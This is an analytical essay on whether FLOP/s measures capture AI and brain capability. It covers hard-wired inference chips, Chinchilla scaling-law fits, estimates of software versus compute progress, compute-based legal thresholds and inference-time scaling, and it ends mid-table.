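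Rounding Llama's parameters to 3 and 6 bits made its answers worse but didn't change the number of operations per token. The FLOP/s figure would also be the same if Taalas had hard-wired a newer and better model with the same number of parameters and layers, because it measures the amount of computation, not how well the network was trained to use it.

### Why software gains stop at the factory

The owner of a GPU can download a better model and run it the same day, but an HC1 can run only the model built into it at the factory. That model, Llama 3.1, came out in mid-2024 and was already more than a year and a half old when the chip appeared.

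Taalas has tried to make the chip quick to replace. A factory builds a chip in layers, first the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), only two of the 100 or more layers change from one model to the next. Bajic says it takes two months to turn a new model into hardware. SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the time to tape-out, when the design goes to the factory. If so, manufacturing would take additional time.

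Some improvements can still be made to a chip that is already in use. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to one of the network's large ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million parameters, the narrow matrices might be 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together have 131,072 parameters, less than 1% as many. An adapter could perhaps be trained to make the model's answers shorter, which would reduce the compute per task. It can't reduce the compute per token, because the fixed circuits still do all their multiplications and the adapter adds a few more.

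Larger models would make the problem more expensive. Bajic told The Next Platform that the next generation could hold 20 billion parameters per chip, and that models with trillions of parameters would need only a few tens of chips. By his own figure, though, one trillion parameters would need 50 chips, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would need 80. Only about 3% of V4-Pro's parameter circuits would be working on any one token. DeepSeek says its V4.1-Flash is as capable as V4-Pro with a quarter of the active parameters. A company running V4-Pro on GPUs could have switched to it in September 2026, but one with V4-Pro built into its chips would have had to replace all 80.

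The brain is more flexible than the HC1 because it changes its synapses throughout life. A child who learns long multiplication no longer has to add up 23 copies of 47 to find 23 × 47, which is a software gain in the ordinary sense. But nobody can copy another person's synapses into their own brain or replace its learning rules.

For fixed hardware, "equivalent FLOP/s" can mean the FLOP/s a GPU needs to run the same network at the same speed, or the FLOP/s it needs to produce equally useful output with any network. The two figures diverge as software improves. Suppose a later model with 0.8 billion active parameters gives answers as good as the HC1's. A GPU could then match the chip's useful output with 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a tenth of the 2.7 × 10¹⁴ it would still need to run the same Llama model at the same speed. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction for the brain. He separates the FLOP/s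 needed to do the brain's tasks by any means from the FLOP/s needed to do them in a brain-like way, and from the FLOP/s needed by a system that engineers could actually find.

### What would settle it

The remaining question is whether the brain gets about as much ability from each equivalent operation as an artificial network does. Researchers could test this on brain circuits whose purpose they understand. They could write a program that does the same job as the circuit, shrink it until it fails, and compare the number of operations in the smallest working version with the count estimated from the circuit's synapses and signals.

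A few cases suggest that a direct program can be much simpler than the biology. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do in a few steps. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce a regular rhythm, and Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate it without modelling neurons at all. But Eve Marder, who studies that circuit, told him that its biology also keeps the transitions between rhythms smooth, which most models fail to reproduce, so a program that looks efficient may omit part of what the circuit does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but at the time of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

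Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which should be possible if one cortical neuron is comparable to a seven-layer network. Success would be strong evidence that the high FLOP/s estimates reflect useful work. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it could be done.

An AI system that matched people on every cognitive task would give the most direct evidence of how much compute human thought needs. If it ran on 10¹² FLOP/s, 10¹⁵ could not be necessary, and Max H would be right that the brain's figure is far above the minimum. If it used 10¹⁷, that would show only that 10¹⁷ was enough, since a better program might need less. To show that the brain's arithmetic is required, someone would have to find tasks that occupy most of the brain and that no program could do much more efficiently than the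 brain does. Christiano expects that such tasks exist, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

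## How closely capability follows training compute

Erdil defended FLOP/s by arguing that a neural network's abilities closely follow the compute used to train and run it. The training half of this claim is easier to check. When developers train networks with the same recipe and vary only the compute, the results fall on a smooth curve. Networks from different years or companies fall on different curves, and the gap between two curves can equal the effect of more than a tenfold change in compute.

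### A formula for prediction error

Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its loss. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

For a transformer with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, the usual formula is

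$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2,085.43 and *β* = 0.3658.

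Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For such a model, the parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the loss is 1.974 and the right token typically gets a probability of 13.9%. Halving both terms would take 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the text. That is 49 times the training compute by the 6*ND* rule, and it would raise the probability to only 15.0%. Even an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would reach 16.2%. Such small differences in probability can accompany large differences in what a model can do, so the loss is hard to interpret by itself.

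### The papers of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text or compute. They advised spending most of any extra compute on a bigger network. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in 2022. After training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, they concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla this way, using 20 tokens of text per parameter. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the 2020 error to small experiments, a parameter count that left out embeddings, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

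The 2022 paper also contained a mistake. Hoffmann's team estimated the best balance in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, fitting the formula above, gave about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got about 20. They also noticed that the original margins of error were so narrow that Hoffmann's team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them. One of the team's lead authors explained that their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, and so had stopped too early.

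The form of the equation still fits well. In *Skaling* (2026), which compares several such formulas, it accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss across one large set of training runs. It is less accurate outside the range of the data it was fitted to. On the same set of runs, its errors for larger models and longer training were two to three times those of a newer formula.

### Paying more in training to pay less per answer

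The formula has separate terms for parameters and text, so a developer can trade one for the other. A smaller model has a larger parameter term, but extra text can offset the increase if it shrinks the data term by the same amount. The smaller model then takes more compute to train but less for each token it produces.

Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's loss from a model half the size. With 35 billion parameters, the parameter term rises from 0.0815 to 0.1037. The parameter and data terms must still add up to 0.1567, so the data term has to fall to 0.0530. That takes 2.6 times as much text, or 3.6 trillion tokens. With half the parameters and 2.6 times the text, training takes 1.3 times the compute.

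| Parameters | Text needed, 2024 constants | Training compute, 2024 constants | Training compute, 2022 constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.92 |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 20 | 1.5 |
| 7 billion | no amount is enough | impossible | 7.6 |

The half-size model takes an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train but uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token, so it offsets the extra training compute after 2.5 trillion tokens of use. The model a fifth the size has to process 98 trillion tokens to do the same. At a tenth of the size, the parameter term alone is 0.1815, more than the 0.1567 available. On these constants, no model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters can match Chinchilla, no matter how much data it is trained on.

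The last column shows how much the results depend on the fit. With the 2022 constants, the half-size model takes less compute to train than the original, because the optimal amount of text per parameter under those constants is far higher than Chinchilla had. The tenth-size model becomes possible with 7.6 times the compute. The 2024 constants fit the data better, but no model used to fit either set trained on more than 500 billion tokens, so the figure of 137 trillion is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 270. The claim that replacing parameters with extra text soon takes much more compute is safer than any particular number in the table.

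Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated this trade-off in 2023, counting distillation as well as longer training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises their estimate as 10 to 100 times the training compute for a tenfold cut in inference compute. With the 2022 constants, the increase needed is close to the bottom of that range. With the 2024 constants, longer training alone can't achieve a tenfold cut from Chinchilla's starting point. Ten times the training compute makes the model 4.6 times smaller, and a hundred times makes it only 5.7 times smaller.

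Companies make this trade on a large scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that Meta trained the Llama 3 models on the same text whatever their size. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore saw about 1,950 tokens per parameter, nearly 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. By the 2024 formula, a model with 34 billion parameters and 650 billion tokens would have reached the same loss for less than a fifth of the training compute. Meta in effect spent 5.7 times as much on training to get a model about a quarter the size. (The constants come from DeepMind's text and recipe, so this is only a rough guide to Meta's.)

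A model's FLOP per token therefore partly reflects a business decision based on how many users the developer expects. Two models built with the same techniques can predict text equally well even though one needs several times the inference compute of the other.

### From loss to test scores

People care about what a model can do, and the loss measures that only indirectly. A tenfold increase in training compute may leave the score on one test almost unchanged while another jumps from poor to good. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, handled this by giving each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*ₜ and a slope *s*, and fitting

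$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - D_t)}}$$

to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The curve is S-shaped. A model far below the difficulty of the test scores near zero, one at exactly that difficulty scores 50%, and one far above it scores near 100%.

Within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 to *C*. On an imaginary test with a slope of 4, that gain would raise a score of 2% to 9%, 50% to 82%, or 95% to 99%. The same increase in compute can therefore change the score a little or a lot, depending on where the model started, because of how the test converts capability into scores.

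Summarizing all of a model's abilities in one number loses some information. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their capability number predicted, and worse on a test of identifying places from images. But for tests with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

Whitfill and colleagues used a measure closer to real work, the time horizon defined by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation. This rose to 95% when the team used the loss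 formula to correct for smaller models having trained for longer than is efficient. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

That is good support for Erdil's regularity, with some reservations. The team estimated the Qwen horizons from other test scores instead of measuring them, and the curve flattened somewhat at the top. More importantly, these comparisons hold the training recipe fixed.

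### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Earlier GPT models had each used far more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, the main stage of learning to predict text, to stay on that trend. OpenAI instead changed its training method, taking a smaller model and putting more compute into post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches the model to reason, follow instructions and carry out tasks.

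GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and it scored at or above the level that tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. tmychow was testing whether extra pre-training had stopped working, because some people had taken GPT-4.5 as evidence that it had. The result is similar on the index from Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gain of 0.49 compared with the 0.39 expected from the Llama families.

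GPT-4.5 therefore scored about as high as its training compute predicted. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, scored 2.65 with less training compute. On the average Llama slope, a gain of 0.56 over GPT-4.5 would take 28 times its training compute, or between 16 and 106 times on the slopes of single families. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which would explain why it trained GPT-5 with less compute.

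GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so some of the gain came from inference compute, which Erdil's claim also covers. But the same company released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 about six months apart. If two models that similar can differ this much in capability relative to their training compute, equal FLOP is weak evidence that a transformer and a brain are equally capable.

### How much of the progress was software

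Researchers express a software gain in training as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Ho and colleagues estimated from the capability index that, at constant training compute, the best models would have gained about 0.30 a year, which is equivalent to cutting the compute needed by a factor of 6 each year. This factor depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate the slope of capability against training compute. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20.

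Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that training efficiency improves 10 times a year, with post-training included, but cautions against putting much trust in such estimates. Developers rarely publish their training compute, tests go out of date within a year or two, and companies may tune their models to the tests. The essay also notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer recipe about a million times more efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to account for that.

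Better text is one explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models from scratch on different combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a compute budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful text selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from nearly everything.

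Gundlach and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the biggest software gains grow with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, over a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the correction of Kaplan's advice by another 3.7, and all the improvements that work equally well at any scale by only 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,400. The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

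The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the slope matter. Tadepalli cites a total of 6,930 from another version of the same paper. That total is twice as large, but the share due to scale is similar. Scale also can't explain all of the improvement. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

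| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Stated range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | none |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The narrow range in the last row covers only the noise in one small experiment. The other ranges are so wide that either compute or software could have produced nearly all the improvement.

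Tadepalli used one of these estimates, the 3.5-fold yearly software gain of Whitfill and colleagues, to calculate how much of the growth in time horizon comes from software. In natural logarithms, that gain is about 1.27 a year, and the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute is 1.50. Software therefore accounts for 1.27 out of 2.77, or 46%, of the growth in time horizon. The uncertainty in the software estimate gives a range of 31 to 71%, and two other sources give 40% and 52%.

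In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, software progress itself depends on compute, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If growth in compute halved, growth in the time horizon would halve too, so we can't conclude that progress would continue at 46% of its present speed if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues' result also suggests that software gains depend on compute, since a gain that appears only at large scale needs both the idea and the scale. In either case, there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from software, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

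### Legal thresholds in training FLOP

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail at reducing risk. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. New small models often beat older large ones, and developers can improve a finished model with methods that add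 little to its training compute.

The calculations in this section support her claim. Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, far below the European threshold. The 14-billion-parameter model with the same loss would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold, although it would predict text no better. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today will take 2.8 × 10²³ in two years.

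Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler described compute as a crude proxy for risk but a useful first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and small developers don't have to prove that their models are harmless. They argued that tests of the model itself should then determine what the developer has to do. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can designate models below the threshold and can change the threshold.

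Gundlach and colleagues' findings support the case for a compute threshold. If the largest software gains go to whoever has the most compute, the newest abilities will tend to appear first in very large training runs, where a threshold would catch them. The threshold would be much less effective against the same abilities two years later, when many more developers can afford them. GPT-5 is also a reason not to rank models above the threshold by training FLOP.

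### What would settle it

Comparing released models can't separate the effect of compute from that of software, because companies improved both at the same time. Patel and Han's grid of recipes and texts is the right kind of experiment to separate them, but its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Repeating it at 10²² or 10²³ FLOP would show whether newer transformer recipes keep about the same advantage at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found among small models, and whether the advantage of better text shrinks. All of Patel and Han's recipes are transformers, so the grid would also need an LSTM to test the much larger gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues expect to grow with scale.

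The most informative run would train a 2019 recipe on a 2019 text collection with the compute of 2025, though it would also be the least attractive commercially. If the result came close to current models, compute would explain most of the progress. If it fell far short while a current recipe did well with the compute of 2019, software would explain most of the progress. If both runs fell short, recent abilities would require newer software and more compute together.

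Any such test would have to include post-training, for which the companies publish almost no figures, and use tasks that nobody could have tuned the models to. It would also have to fix how long each model may run before answering, since a weaker model given more time can sometimes match a stronger one.

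## How closely capability follows the compute used to run a model

Erdil's defence of FLOP/s also depends on capability following the compute used to run a network. A developer can use more compute on each answer by running a larger network, which does more FLOP for every token, or by having the same network write more tokens. Both usually improve the answer. But a large network sometimes does no better than a smaller one released months later, and extra tokens help less as the network writes more of them.

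### More FLOP per token

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made all five by distilling its 671-billion-parameter R1 model into existing open models. The five models use every parameter for every token, so by the 2*N* rule they need between 3 × 10⁹ and 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a factor of 47.

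Each model had to add up lists of whole numbers from 0 to 100, check whether strings of brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of binary digits held an even or odd number of ones, and find the number at a given position in a list. For each task, the team generated 100 random problems at each of 12 sizes, from 2 to 500 items, for a total of 4,800 problems. Any answer that ran past 75,000 tokens counted as wrong.

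The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the number of items *n*:

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success on the easiest problems, and *p*<sub>∞</sub> is the level at which that chance settles on very long ones. On yes-or-no questions, *p*<sub>∞</sub> can be about 50%, because the model can guess. The number *ν* sets how quickly the chance of success falls, so a more capable model has a larger *ν*.

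On addition, *ν* rose from 26.4 for the smallest model to 363.5 for the largest. If success started at 100% and fell towards zero, the smallest model would have an even chance of adding 18 numbers correctly, and the largest would have an even chance with 252. A model with the same small chance of making a mistake at every number would produce this kind of curve. That chance would be about 3.7% for the smallest model and 0.27% for the largest.

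Capability grew more slowly than model size. For addition, *ν* rose in proportion to *N* to the power 0.69 (95% range 0.53 to 0.85), so a model with ten times the parameters could handle problems about five times as long. The best estimates of the exponent for the other three tasks also lay between 0 and 1.

The larger models used hardly fewer tokens. In the look-up task, doubling the length of the list made correct answers 43 to 48% longer, while doubling the number of parameters made them about 2% shorter, with an uncertainty range from 20% shorter to 19% longer. That range is wide enough that the largest model, which is 47 times the size of the smallest, could use only a third as many tokens. Still, Laber and colleagues found no consistent sign that larger models used fewer tokens across the four tasks. They suggest that adding *n* numbers takes a certain number of steps whatever the size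 of the model, and that developers may have rewarded correct answers without rewarding short ones.

A few lines of ordinary code can do these tasks perfectly, so results on them are weak evidence of how well a model can do research or programming. Larger models have usually also been trained with more compute, as the larger Llama 3 models were. Part of their advantage may therefore come from what they learned in training rather than from the extra arithmetic they do per token, and comparing models within one family can't separate the two.

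FLOP per token is a much less reliable guide to capability across model generations than within one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is more capable than the smaller V4-Flash, but in DeepSeek's own tests, the newer V4.1-Flash base model matches V4-Pro's with a third of the FLOP per written token. GPT-5 also outscored GPT-4.5 despite being built from a smaller starting model, though it had the advantage of long reasoning.

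### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) divides the ways of using more tokens into sequential methods, which extend a single attempt, and parallel methods, which start several.

Longer reasoning lets a model carry out more steps in a row. A single forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can include. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result in the next pass and continue from there. A model adding 100 numbers can write a running total after each one instead of producing the sum in a single pass.

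In repeated sampling, the software runs the model several times in parallel on the same question. The answers differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 5%, that comes to 40% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100.

When a model answers the same question many times, the software has to choose one of the answers. Choosing the most common one works only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. A model that gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one specific wrong answer 40% of the time will do worse as the number of samples grows. The software can instead use a checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program or a second network trained to score answers. Repeated sampling is most useful where checking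 an answer is much easier than producing one.

Search combines the two approaches. The software scores unfinished attempts, drops the weak ones and extends the promising ones in several directions. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls refinement loops the defining theme of the 2025 puzzle-solving competition. In these loops, a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle, using feedback on how well the last version did.

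The amount of search a program does can also be a poor guide to its capability when comparing different designs. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million chess positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, a more complex game, while examining far fewer positions, because one of its networks proposed good moves and another evaluated the resulting positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played strongly without any search, but was much stronger with it.

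### Why each gain costs a multiple of the last

Accuracy often rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derived this pattern from a theory in which a model solves a problem by moving, partly at random, through a network of skills.

A simpler example with repeated sampling gives the same shape. Suppose a test has 90 problems, and a model's chance of solving each one on a single attempt is 1 in 10 for the first 30, 1 in 100 for the next 30, and 1 in 1,000 for the last 30. A perfect checker picks out any correct answer.

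| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, on average | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | |
| 10 | 23 | 20 |
| 100 | 52 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 11 |

In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase lets the model solve another group of problems and adds nearly the same number of correct answers. The curve flattens once the model has solved every problem. It would flatten earlier and at a lower score if the test included problems the model could never solve.

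### Ord's reading of the o1 charts

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. It included two charts of o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The first plotted the score against the compute used to answer, and the second plotted it against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

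The philosopher Toby Ord noted in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the line for inference compute was steeper than the line for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each axis appeared to cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for every tenfold increase.

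Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training. (The rounded scores give about 4,300 times, which is close enough given how rough the chart readings are.) A later OpenAI chart fits his estimate. In it, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, spread over o1 and its successor o3, raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

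He found a similar climb in scores, from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. He says this pattern is common, especially on tests that need a lot of reasoning, but that scores for some combinations of model, method and test level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

Training compute and the compute used to run a model also work together. In an earlier analysis, Ord found that reinforcement learning improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length, but much more by allowing the model to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. This training added only about 1% to the total training compute. Most of the gain therefore came from the longer reasoning, which uses more compute every time a user asks a question.

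Epoch AI replied that Ord had read the slopes from only a few points on axes without numbers, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. Better algorithms can also change the slope for reinforcement learning. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable tests, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total compute.

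Those criticisms apply mainly to the 10,000-fold figure. Evidence from more models supports the 100-fold figure for inference. Epoch AI thinks the returns to inference could be even better, because Ord mostly counted longer reasoning and left out methods such as repeated sampling.

However, neither figure can serve as a general rule for converting between training compute and inference compute. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference compute. Ord's result leads to the same conclusion, since a model that hasn't learned to use long reasoning will not gain much from 100 times the tokens.

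### Where the curve flattens

A score can't exceed 100%, so the straight part of the curve must eventually flatten. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for test scores, if a model needs 100 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%, it needs another 13-fold increase to reach 95%, or another 200-fold increase, approximately, to reach 99%. This flattening comes from the test, so a harder test might show that the model was still improving.

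Other limits come from the model. Laber and colleagues cite several studies of mathematics and logic problems in which accuracy fell, or rose and then fell, as reasoning grew longer. These results suggest that each kind of problem has a best reasoning length, beyond which a model may switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can consider at once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit is 1 million tokens. Past that point, the software has to replace earlier reasoning with a summary. Ord guesses that this would make the curve somewhat less steep. Running several copies of the model in parallel might then become competitive, although the copies would also have to exchange summaries. Published curves usually stop well before this limit, so his guess remains untested.

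ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. The games come without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the test and plots each model's score against its cost at several reasoning levels. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the curves typically level off as thinking time increases.

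The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's official software because the software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a setup that kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of cutting it off. The score rose, and the model used fewer output tokens because it no longer had to work out the same things again. ARC Prize responded that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

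In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, under two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard software and the model's maximum reasoning effort. With software that preserved its reasoning and the "high" effort setting, Astra scored 99.9% and the run cost $19,000, or 27% less. The two runs differed in both effort and software, so they don't isolate the effect of either, but they show that the same model can score higher for less money. A curve of capability against inference compute therefore describes a model run in a particular way.

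### People and machines with more time

Ord argues that extra inference compute gives a model more time to solve a problem but does not make it more intelligent. People can also take more time, and they may benefit from it either more or less than a machine does.

The writer Gwern Branwen had raised this problem in the 2024 discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. His example was correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move. As he understood the history, old chess programs did best in fast games, and human experts outplayed them when both sides had more time. The experts examined a few important lines in depth, while the programs spread their effort over a vast number of moves. Looking one move further ahead multiplied the number of positions to examine, so extra time helped the programs little.

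If Gwern is right, no single number of FLOP/s is equivalent to a person's thinking. Suppose a person's score on some task rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in time, and a machine's rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in total compute. Suppose also that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ties with the person after one minute.

| Time allowed | Person's score | Machine's score at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | FLOP/s needed to match the person |
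| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 50 | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 minutes | 70 | 60 | 10¹⁶ |
| 100 minutes | 90 | 70 | 10¹⁷ |

The person's brain hasn't changed, but its apparent equivalent in FLOP/s has risen a hundredfold. If extra time helped the machine more than the person, the equivalent would fall.

Erdil replied that the old programs' defeats fit his view that they were merely slow, since a human slowed down tenfold would also lose to other humans given equal time. That explains why the programs lost, but not why they would fall further behind as the games got longer. A slowed human who gained as much as everyone else from each doubling of time would stay the same distance behind.

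Gwern offered his account of correspondence chess as his understanding, without measurements, but machines do differ from each other in the way he described. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's style of program gained more strength from extra thinking time than conventional game engines did. So even within one game, the compute one program needs to match another can depend on the time limit. Ord has since asked whether language models gain as much from ten times the tokens as people do from ten times as long. Without measurements of both on the same tasks, anyone who claims that a brain is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has to specify how long the brain and the machine are given to think.

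### When inference compute gives the right ranking

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are close to the ideal case for ranking models by inference compute, because one company released all three versions together. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Sol, Terra and Luna at maximum reasoning effort and gave them scores of 59, 55 and 51 on an index that combines several tests. Terra scored 4 points higher than Luna and cost about 2.5 times as much per task. Sol scored another 4 points higher and cost $1.04 per task, about twice as much as Terra.

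Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, one point more than Sol, but cost about three times as much per task. Someone judging the two by cost would expect a much larger gap in score. Price is only a rough guide to FLOP, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the active parameter counts needed for a direct comparison.

Even within one model family, the total FLOP spent on a question can rank models wrongly, because a small model can use a lot of compute on repeated attempts. The addition results from Laber and colleagues allow a rough calculation, assuming that a checker recognises the correct sum, every attempt is independent and equally long, and the success rate starts at 100% and falls towards zero.

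| Numbers to add | Attempts needed, 1.5 billion parameters | Attempts needed, 70 billion parameters | Model that uses less compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6.6 | 1.1 | small, by 8 times |
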